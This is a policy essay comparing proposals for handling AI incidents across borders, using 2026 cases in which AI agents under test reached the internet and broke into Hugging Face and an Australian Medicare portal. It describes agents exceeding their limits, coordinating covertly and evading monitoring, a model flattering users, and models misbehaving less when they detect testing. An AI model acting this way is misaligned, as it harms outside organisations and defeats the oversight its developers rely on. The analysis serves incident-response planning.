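Suppose an AI agent at a developer in California breaks into the network of a payroll firm in Bolivia. The UN's 2024 recommendations would let Bolivia describe the episode at the next policy dialogue. The Venice plan would have Bolivia's AI safety authority, if it had one, call its American counterpart and follow the joint contingency plan. Under the protocols discussed in London, the American institute might have no partner in Bolivia to call. Cormann's centre could alert Bolivia, but only after the developer had noticed the breach and reported it.

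| Proposal | Membership | Powers | Trigger | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible future UN agency | UN member states, on terms not yet set | Monitoring, verification, enforcement, coordination of emergency responses | Conditions for creating the agency, but none for declaring an emergency | Not specified |
| Venice body | National AI safety authorities, with no list of countries | Ensuring minimum preparations; later, perhaps, penalties through market access | Tripwires, with no agreed levels | Not specified |
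| London protocols | Existing AI safety institutes | None over the institutes | Left to national rules | The institutes' own staff |
| Cormann's centre | Governments and AI companies, with no list of either | Coordinating alerts | A company's report, with no threshold | Not specified |

Supporters could settle membership and staffing through negotiation, but their disagreement over powers is harder to resolve because enforcement and emergency response require different things from companies. Cormann wanted companies to report without fear of penalties, while the Venice scientists wanted the option of shutting countries out of markets. The London participants had warned that punitive rules discourage companies from disclosing incidents. A developer that expects to be penalized for calling on Friday night will probably call its lawyers first, and Bolivia will lose hours as a result. One solution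 would be to have different people take reports and impose penalties, but in the UN advisory body's list of possible functions, the same agency does both.

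## The case for extending the existing cyber response teams

In the Bolivian example, the payroll firm's staff would probably first notice a login at an odd hour or files leaving the network. They could not tell whether the intruder was a criminal, a spy or an unsupervised AI agent. They would call their usual contact for break-ins, and a separate AI body would hear about it second-hand, if at all.

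The existing cyber response teams already have a directory of counterparts abroad, a way to check that a message is genuine, and the Traffic Light Protocol for marking how widely information may be shared. A new body would lack all three. Supporters of extending the existing teams argue that they mainly need people who understand AI. A new body would have to hire from the same small pool of specialists and then spend years building relationships with counterparts abroad.

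*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some critics of the AI companies make a similar argument. They ask why Anthropic and OpenAI rely so heavily on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, including for help after the Hugging Face breach, when established incident response firms exist. One plausible answer is that most response firms lack these organisations' knowledge of how models behave. The case for extending the existing teams depends on how easily cyber responders could acquire that knowledge.

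### Carnegie Mellon's AI team

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which set up the first cyber response team in 1988, launched an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in August 2023 and had it fully running by October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* covers a 2024 security conference talk in which the team's leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, described its first six months.

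The team is modelled on an ordinary cyber team and keeps the existing rules of engagement. It has a group that responds to incidents, tools for finding vulnerabilities, a process for managing them, and a service that tracks new threats. Machine learning practitioners work alongside network engineers and database administrators.

The first lesson they reported was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", and they considered existing cybersecurity processes mature enough to adapt. But they also found that the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder, and that the tools for finding vulnerabilities "aren't there yet". McIlvenny expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change.

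The first lesson partly reflects the team's remit. AISIRT deals with vulnerabilities in AI systems that defence and national security organisations use. These include ordinary software flaws, weaknesses that an adversary can exploit in a model, and flaws that allow combined cyber and AI attacks. All of them give an attacker an opening, so they unsurprisingly looked like cyber vulnerabilities. The team's first six months provide little evidence about a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions, or an agent that exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved.

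The lesson has held up within that remit. In 2026 CERT/CC, which is at the same institute, disclosed the flaw in Hugging Face's library with the same kind of notice it has used for flaws in wireless earbuds.

Krishnan and Hebert, the Carnegie Mellon deans who wanted to repeat the success of 1988, called in 2023 for a national "AI Lead Rapid Response Team". The US government has instead divided the work among existing agencies.

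### What the United States has built since 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 clearly endorses extending the existing teams' work to AI. It calls for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine" in government and business. NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and on equipment such as "fly-away kits", the portable gear that responders take to a victim's site. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was to revise its response playbooks for AI.

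The Department of Homeland Security was also told to establish an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Companies in many industries already use centres of this type to warn each other about threats. The AI centre would pass warnings about AI security between sectors such as energy and banking.

CISA had already run two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, it used the second to test a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA also intended the playbook to guide work with international partners.

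NIST has also been working on its general guide to incident response, which dates from 2004. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, considered how to update it and noted that an AI system can play several roles in an incident. One of these roles, the target of an attack, fits the working definition that NIST shares with CISA's playbook. In industry, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) aligned its response framework with NIST's guide and added a section on dividing responsibilities between a model's provider and its customers. That division matters in an emergency because a customer may see the damage while only the provider can change the model.

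A company with an urgent warning could soon have to decide which of several information-sharing groups to tell first. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). Its purpose resembles that of the centre in the Action Plan. In August an industry alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026).

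Existing arrangements are also weaker than the argument for extension assumes. The United States would be adding AI to a reporting system that it has not finished building for ordinary cyberattacks. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but the rule to implement it was still awaiting White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). That month, the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, while a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information was close to expiring (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, citing Reuters). CISA has no place in the task force, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

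### The ten practices of October 2026

The most detailed attempt to extend the existing teams followed the agent breaches of summer 2026. On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, CISA and NSA (signals intelligence) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

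The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies count the action as instructed. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

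The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into a supplier's network causes both at once. But the agencies' definition of a control incident also covers events that a cyber team has no particular training for, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment, contacting outsiders without permission or moving physical machinery.

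A few days later, NSA (2026) described control incidents differently in its press release, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The joint definition includes incidents that affect no one outside the company, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring during a test, which the press release's wording might exclude. All three of the NSA's examples involve networks or data, which suggests the agencies were mostly thinking about hacking.

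| Stage | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; inform the public |

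Much of the detail is ordinary security advice, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and routing its internet traffic through a monitored gateway, but some is specific to AI. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit badly configured systems. They also advise developers to watch for ways an agent could copy a model's weights (its trained parameters) or run the model unobserved, to use disposable test systems where possible, and to restrict communication between agents to prevent unauthorised coordination.

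The agencies warn against relying solely on AI to monitor AI, but this advice may be hard to follow. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

The practices lack a shared severity scale, which is a gap for an international responder. Each organisation is supposed to devise its own scores, so two developers could rate similar breaches quite differently. The agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work.

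Another objection is that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed", according to the summary of *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026). The agencies do ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and to open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, but these steps are voluntary. A payroll firm with an agent in its network also needs to know what it can ask for. In a checklist, the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks companies whether their response plans cover a break-in by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers.

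This gap is an argument for using cyber teams. National teams already exist to help hacked organisations, and they can do so without waiting for a developer to volunteer. An AI body built around relations with developers would have to learn how to help those organisations.

### A software flaw and a model failure compared

How much cyber teams would have to change to take on AI incidents depends on whether their methods work when the fault lies in a model. In an abstract for NIST's May workshop, Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that the methods do not transfer directly (NIST, 2026). He wrote that each phase of the standard response "requires rethinking" when the target of an attack is a model or an agent.

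The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is a well-documented case to compare with dnsmasq. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

| Stage | Software flaw | Model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A researcher finds a fault, or a program crashes | Someone notices a pattern across many outputs |
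| Reproduction | The same input usually triggers it again | The same prompt can produce a different answer |
| Cause | Particular lines of code | Training that shaped billions of parameters |
| Containment | Disconnect machines or block traffic | Restrict or withdraw the model, if a company hosts it |
| Repair | A patch | A filter, new instructions, an older version or retraining |
| Confirmation | Repeat the attack and read the new code | Test many times and estimate the remaining risk |

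OpenAI's automated tests and its trials with a small group of users had looked good before release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI recognised the problem within days of release, partly because users complained. No single compliment would have revealed the problem, which lay in the pattern of the model's replies.

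AI failures can be harder to reproduce than software flaws. Anyone with a vulnerable copy of dnsmasq can trigger its flaw by sending it the same malformed data. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so an investigator may have to repeat a prompt hundreds of times to see a rare failure once. Agents' failures are even harder to reproduce, because their actions also depend on the files, web pages and messages they encountered. If the company hasn't kept a record of that material, nobody may be able to recreate the incident.

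Simon Kelley could find and change the faulty lines in dnsmasq, but OpenAI could offer only a probable explanation for its model's flattery. It believed that several changes, each of which had looked useful, had together weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. One of them was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This explanation is useful for planning the next training run, but it doesn't identify a part of the model that someone could correct.

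The model was easier to contain and repair. OpenAI changed its standing instructions late on a Sunday and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about a day and required nothing from users.

But OpenAI could go back to the previous version only because it did not have the fault to the same degree. When every version shares a weakness, the company can filter inputs and outputs or retrain the model. Retraining adjusts the model's parameters using examples or rewards that favour the desired behaviour. A typical software patch changes only a few lines of code, whereas retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. The model may also learn to avoid the fault only in situations that resemble the training examples.

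Rare failures are hard to confirm by testing. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one conversation out of 10,000. If people hold ten million conversations with it each day, it will fail about 1,000 times daily, yet an engineer who runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

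This arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble real use. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that models covertly misbehaved less often when they detected that they were being tested. Clean test results may therefore make a repair look more effective than it is.

These differences matter less to a coordination centre, which would leave the retraining to the company. The centre would still have to decide whether a report is credible and whether the company has fixed the problem. Outsiders could check both for dnsmasq because its code is public. To check a hosted model, they would need staff who know how to test it and access that only the company can give.

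### Restricting a model, and why nobody can recall its weights

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) drew on cybersecurity to set out what a developer could do when a released model turned out to be dangerous. The developer could block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove a feature, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. It recommended that developers keep control of access, maintain an emergency team and get business customers to accept these measures in advance. A hospital that has built its appointment system on a model, for example, will object if the model is shut down without warning.

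The paper was written when the main concern was what users might do with a released model. In the 2026 breaches, agents got out while developers were testing them, so withdrawing a product from customers would not have helped. Under the October practices, developers should therefore build mechanisms that can rapidly block or terminate an agent's activity. Even a fast shutdown leaves work to do in other people's networks, where an agent may have created accounts or copied passwords. Cyber teams routinely find and remove these.

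O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models because most of their measures cannot be enforced on such models. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on private hardware, so the developer cannot stop them by closing an account or shutting down a server. A hosting site can delete its copy, but other copies remain. Users can also remove safeguards built into the weights by training the model further.

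Hosted models can also have this problem. Raunak and Cihon's examples of misuse include using distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to produce an uncensored version, which would still work if the original were shut down.

Cyber response teams have experience with dangerous tools that nobody can recall. In April 2017 an anonymous group leaked EternalBlue, an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, and the WannaCry attack in May spread through machines that still lacked it. The useful response was to protect the targets, and the same approach would work against an open-weight model that is good at hacking. Responders could use similar models to find flaws before attackers do, then get them fixed.

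The cyber teams' approach works much less well for an AI model that helps people make biological weapons, because there is no patch to send out. Responders could warn health authorities and companies that make DNA to order, but cyber teams have had little reason to build relationships with either.

### What cyber teams could and could not take on now

Cyber response teams could begin with intrusions into AI systems. If intruders copy a company's model or tamper with its training data, responders can preserve the logs, trace the access and fix the vulnerability, although they would need an AI specialist to judge how the tampering affected the model.

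The existing teams could also handle intrusions by AI systems. The payroll firm in Bolivia needs much the same help whether the intruder is a person or an agent. If it is an agent, the team would also have to identify the developer and persuade it to stop the agent and hand over its records.

Cyber response teams are less suited to incidents without an attacker. At the NIST workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented its 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents. The analysis separates intentional failures, such as poisoned training data, from unintentional ones, such as discrimination, user error and "data drift", where the data a system receives changes over time. A cyber team has no intruder to remove when, for example, a lending model starts rejecting good applicants because the economy has changed.

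Biological misuse calls for different expertise. Suppose a developer finds that a user has obtained instructions for making a virus more contagious. A cyber team could preserve the account records, but it couldn't judge whether the instructions would work, and sending them to its usual contacts to assess would spread them further. Marking the message red under the Traffic Light Protocol would limit who received it, but the team would still have to know which biologists and police officers to send it to.

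Psychological harm is further still from a cyber team's work. If a chatbot reinforces someone's delusions over several weeks, every computer involved may be working normally. The evidence is in private conversations, and the person's most urgent need may be medical care. There would be little to enter in CISA's reporting form, which Mascellino reports now includes more detail from a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Raunak and Cihon put bioweapon assistance and encouragement of self-harm in a separate workstream from attacks on AI, so NIST does not seem to think updating cyber guidance will be enough.

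Supporters of extension could respond by proposing a narrower job for cyber teams, which would take the first call on any AI incident, handle intrusions themselves and pass the rest to health authorities, police or AI safety institutes. This is ordinary coordination work, and victims would not have to diagnose the incident before asking for help. The teams would still need staff who can recognise a biological or psychiatric emergency, and contacts in fields where they have few. Maintainers such as Kelley are already struggling with a flood of bug reports from AI-based research, so the teams would also need more money and people.

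## The case for linking national authorities by agreed procedures

American authorities could force the developer in California to stop its agent and hand over the logs, because a government can pass laws that bind companies on its territory and punish those that disobey. Neither a cyber team in Bolivia nor an international coordination centre could force the developer to do this.

Supporters of linking national authorities argue that each government should first build the capacity to handle AI incidents at home. International work would then consist of keeping contact points, agreeing when and how to warn other countries, and practising together. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) take this view of open-weight models. They want national security, cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies to set up AI incident teams and connect them through joint drills and shared protocols.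 They write that national reporting systems should be compatible, but that the domestic ability to detect, classify and respond to incidents "must come first".

Legal power over a developer matters most for models that the company hosts, since nobody can recall an open-weight model.

### A national incident regime in three phases

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), from Apollo Research, gives the most detailed plan for using that power. It proposes a mandatory system for the United States that would cover only threats to national security, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system.

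The first phase begins before a frontier model is released, when its developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help people who lack security training find and exploit software flaws. The developer could support this with a trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it. After release, any event that weakens a claim counts as an incident. For example, the developer would have to report finding that the model had coached someone through an attack on an electricity substation.

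Ortega prefers this test to the OECD's, which is whether an event "could plausibly" lead to harm. Suppose a developer's staff learn that someone will use their model to flood a water treatment plant's network with traffic. Ortega's test would have them check what the company had claimed, whereas under the OECD's they would have to guess whether the attack could endanger the water supply, perhaps with no water engineer to ask.

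A developer could reduce its reporting duties by claiming very little. Ortega suggests that a government agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But staff would then have to decide what is unacceptable, which brings back some of the guesswork. Ortega also leaves open how strong the evidence against a claim must be. If weak evidence were enough, developers could have to report every new trick that gets past a model's safeguards.

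In the second phase, the developer notifies the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, through an emergency phone line or a short form. The agency then coordinates containment if necessary. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) gives the example of a user getting help with a bioweapon, in which case the agency would bring together specialists in AI, bioweapons and pandemics. The 24 hours start at discovery, and Ortega does not say how hard a developer must look for incidents.

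The third phase starts once the immediate danger has passed. The agency can demand documents, logs and access to the model to find the cause. It can then order changes, which can apply to every relevant developer as well as the one that reported the incident.

Ortega follows a hypothetical case through all three phases. An attacker uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer blocks the attacker and phones the agency six hours after discovering the plot, and the agency warns the grid and passes the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days later the agency starts to investigate and finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past the filter that screens the model's inputs and outputs. The agency then orders developers to test their models against that trick before release.

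### What nuclear power, aviation and biology labs already do

Ortega defends each phase by pointing to American rules for three industries in which the worst accidents could kill thousands of people within months.

| Sector | Deadline for telling the authorities | Example of emergency action | Measures to prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity | Partial evacuation about 56 hours after the Three Mile Island meltdown | At least two government inspectors at every plant |
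| Aviation | Immediately | Closure of US airspace within an hour of the first strike on the World Trade Center | Reinforced cockpit doors |
| Life sciences | 24 hours after an organism escapes containment | Quarantine in Singapore during the 2003 SARS outbreak, which did not involve a US lab | Inspections without warning at labs that hold dangerous organisms |

These industries also report near misses. In 2024 a power company told the nuclear regulator that a backup containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although no reactor was close to melting down. A single accident can change the rules for a whole industry. According to Ortega, the aviation regulator raised the minimum flying experience for airline co-pilots from 190 hours to 1,500 after the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407.

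The parallels support fast reporting better than they support the proposed definition of an incident. A nuclear operator can tell whether an emergency cooling system switched on, but it is harder for an AI developer to judge whether an event weakens an argument about cyber risk.

Aviation also separates investigation from rulemaking. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot make rules, which is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration. Ortega's AI agency would both investigate and give orders, so a developer might hesitate to speak openly to it.

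Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, had earlier proposed a voluntary, confidential reporting hub at NIST, partly because NIST has no enforcement role. They estimated that it would cost 10 to 25 million dollars a year. Companies with something to hide would probably report less to a voluntary hub than companies that want to help. But mandatory reporting may cost more. Croxton and colleagues put the 2024 funding for the unfinished US system for reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure at 73.9 million dollars.

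Ortega's regime also has gaps that matter for the incidents of 2026. It applies to models that a developer has released to the public, but the agents in those breaches escaped during testing. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for models they use internally, and leaves open how the regime would treat open-weight models. California and the European Union already require some developers to report serious incidents, but there, as in Ortega's proposal, companies report to their own regulator. The proposal does not require the agency to tell other countries.

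### Procedures that need no new treaty

Suppose the electricity grid in Ortega's example were in Spain. The American agency would have to know whom to call in Madrid, and officials there would have to know what they could ask for. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to settle such questions before a crisis. They think a binding international agreement is unattainable for now, because the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry with one and China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights.

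They recommend that states keep draft treaties ready, and also recommend procedures that existing organisations can activate under their own mandates. The Financial Stability Board, for example, has arrangements for coordinating governments in a crisis and could extend them to financial shocks that AI causes. If trading agents built on one company's model all began selling at once, regulators could use those arrangements without signing a new agreement. Governments could also agree on "red lines" that trigger a procedure. For instance, evidence that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon might prompt a warning to other countries.

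The Chatham House paper recommends domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions already defined in law. A government could then demand data from a company at short notice, temporarily restrict an AI system and open channels to other governments, with courts and transparency rules to prevent abuse. The paper also recommends that AI safety institutes in allied countries form rapid-response teams, since they already test models together and have agreements with developers. It says a formal international organisation for crisis response may be feasible one day, but that the institutes' network is a better place to start.

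The paper's main evidence for preparing at both levels is WannaCry, ransomware that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web address. Informal contacts among experts served Britain fairly well, but Chatham House finds that the attack led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. Better procedures might have got advice to hospitals sooner, but finding the web address still required someone who could read the code.

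Ready-made procedures are most useful where an organisation already has the relevant job. Central banks would know whom to contact in a financial panic, as would health ministries in an outbreak. No organisation has the equivalent job of responding to an AI agent running out of control in a payroll firm's network.

### The nuclear notification convention

Nuclear safety has had a working system of linked national authorities for forty years. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout, and Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening.

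Five months after the explosion, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It came into force on 27 October because it needed only three states' consent and a thirty-day wait. According to the Chatham House paper, Cold War tensions had previously blocked binding agreements on nuclear safety.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* applies when an accident could send a dangerous amount of radioactive material into another country. The state where it happens must tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, where and when. It must then keep supplying details, such as the weather and the protective measures it has taken. According to the treaty's preamble, states need this information "as early as possible" to limit the harm across borders.

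In the IAEA's nuclear emergency system, each member state names a contact point that other countries can reach at any hour. The agency's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna is also on call around the clock. National authorities can file reports through a web portal, and the centre passes the information on. The centre has a coordinating role and cannot order anyone to shut down a reactor. This system is the best working example of linked national authorities, and it depends on a permanent international office.

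The duty to notify does not guarantee a warning. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance found in spent nuclear fuel. When the IAEA asked its members, none reported an accident that could explain the readings. European scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses spent fuel. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and the convention gave nobody the power to inspect it. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to endanger health.

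Other countries at least knew something had happened, because radiation crosses borders and instruments can measure it. An AI agent leaves traces in the networks it enters and in its developer's logs. The payroll firm might notice a strange login, but if an agent disabled its own monitoring inside a developer's test system, no foreign government would detect it. A state could break a promise to report such an event without other countries finding out.

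A government that wanted to keep its promise might also struggle to work out which countries to warn. Nuclear officials can use the wind to do this, but officials tracking an AI agent would need the developer's logs to learn which countries it had reached. They might need legal powers like those in Ortega's third phase to get the logs. Those powers would have to apply during the emergency, whereas Ortega's agency would use them only after the danger had passed.

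### How ready national authorities are

If national capacity has to come first, many governments still have much of it to build. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, used public documents to assess 24 countries as of the end of August 2026. About two-thirds had "relatively stable arrangements" for monitoring AI risks. Only around 40% had them for responding to incidents, fewer than 30% for warning other countries and exercising with them, and about a quarter for reporting incidents.

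To count towards the incident response figure, a country needed an emergency plan that covers AI, and needed to have rehearsed an AI emergency or dealt with a real one since 2024. It also needed some arrangement for coordination, recovery or learning from the event. Roughly ten of the 24 countries therefore have both a plan and some practice. Others may have a plan they have never used, but Qiao and colleagues publish no separate figures for plans and drills.

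The world is probably less prepared than this sample. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and only Egypt, Ethiopia and India represent the lower-middle and low-income groups. The selection also depended partly on how much information was publicly available. However, the assessment may understate preparedness in the sampled countries, because governments may keep emergency plans secret and the assessors could count only what they found.

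Qiao and colleagues recommend much the same international arrangements as other supporters of linked authorities: specialist contact points, shared criteria for escalating an incident, deadlines for responding and joint exercises. They cite Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization and several countries practised sharing information and mobilising staff for a major disease outbreak. Countries could hold an AI exercise before all of them had finished their plans. It could reveal problems in time to fix them, such as a contact point that nobody answers or an official who has no authority to release a developer's logs.

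### Countries with no developer to regulate

Bolivia is not among the 24 countries, and it would be in a weak position in a network where each authority mainly contributes power over its own country's companies. The American authority could compel the developer in California, while Bolivia could offer only evidence from the payroll firm's machines.

The Chatham House paper recognises the danger, noting that lower-income countries that suffered from the 2008 financial crisis had little influence over the rules that followed. Yet its plan would begin with teams from allied countries, perhaps through the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. It also names nine "middle powers" as examples of countries that crisis negotiations depend on, none of them in Africa or Latin America.

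It replies that countries with less capacity could rely on regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities. A South American hub could examine the payroll firm's machines and deal with the American authority on Bolivia's behalf. Qiao and colleagues also propose cheap testing tools, regional training and materials in local languages. A contact point costs far less than a laboratory, and a national cyber team could serve as one.

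These measures would give Bolivia expertise but no leverage over the developer. The nuclear convention offers more, because a country does not need its own reactors to receive a warning. A similar duty for AI would normally require a treaty, which supporters of ready-made procedures are trying to avoid. The United States could create part of that duty alone. If Congress set up the agency that Ortega proposes, it could also require the agency to warn any country whose networks an American company's agent had entered. Bolivia would then receive warnings for as long as Congress kept the law in place.

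## Who was told, and when, in the AI agent breaches of 2026

In 2026 a technology company, a government agency and three unnamed businesses were in the same position as the invented Bolivian payroll firm. AI agents that American developers were training or testing reached the open internet and got through weak points in these organisations' security. The time before anyone else heard about a breach ranged from about a day to several months.

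| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal | Gemini test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 9–13 July | 19 June | May |
| Developer found out | 19–20 July | By 12 August | Date not public |
| Developer told the victim | 20 July | 10 September | Date not public |
| Governments heard | Law enforcement by 16 July; European Commission by 21 July | Central cyber officials and the Prime Minister's office about 19 September | No notice reported |
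| Public heard | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | By 24 September | 18 September |
| Investigators | Both companies, with outside security firms; METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI; Australian government agencies | Google and its testing partner, Irregular |

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the attack well before OpenAI did. According to the company's dates, as given in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first action it could recover took place early on 9 July, the agents entered its live systems on 11 July, and it cut off their access on 13 July. It announced the attack three days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had gone to law enforcement and was working with outside forensic specialists. The company knew that AI agents were responsible but apparently not whose they were.

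OpenAI describes its side in a technical report. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, but staff did not connect it with the attack in the news. The next day they found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them, and its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

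OpenAI told the public on 21 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI noticed the threat only after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been alerted. This account fits the dates OpenAI gave. OpenAI halted the test soon after the 19 July alert and stopped all use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July, but it found another version from the same family still running on 29 July.

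OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the test that would later produce the breach, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. The responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

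On 6 July, however, a day after finding the damage, OpenAI reported a flaw in the server's software to JFrog, which makes the software. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for telling anyone that its agents had exploited the flaw.

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had worked together. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and everything after OpenAI discovered the breach. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted appropriately given what it knew and when. Hugging Face's records support the dates of the intrusion, but the account of who at OpenAI knew what,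 and why they didn't act sooner, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The Australian side is unusually well documented because the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them.

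OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a search through billions of past training and test runs. It published its report on Hugging Face on 26 August. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address where the public can send security tips.

The email was about a "security vulnerability". OpenAI explained that a model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings. The company said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia did not notice the message until a daily check of the inbox the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. On Monday, after the weekend, the agency's security team began checking whether the flaw was real, and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September.

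The Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI emailed the agency and 92 days after the agent got in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to email the agency. The remaining nine days of delay were within the Australian government.

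Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September that the government had made the announcement itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the hack in a speech to the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that the hack might have affected three other government systems. The government has since set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies, and the case has strengthened its argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

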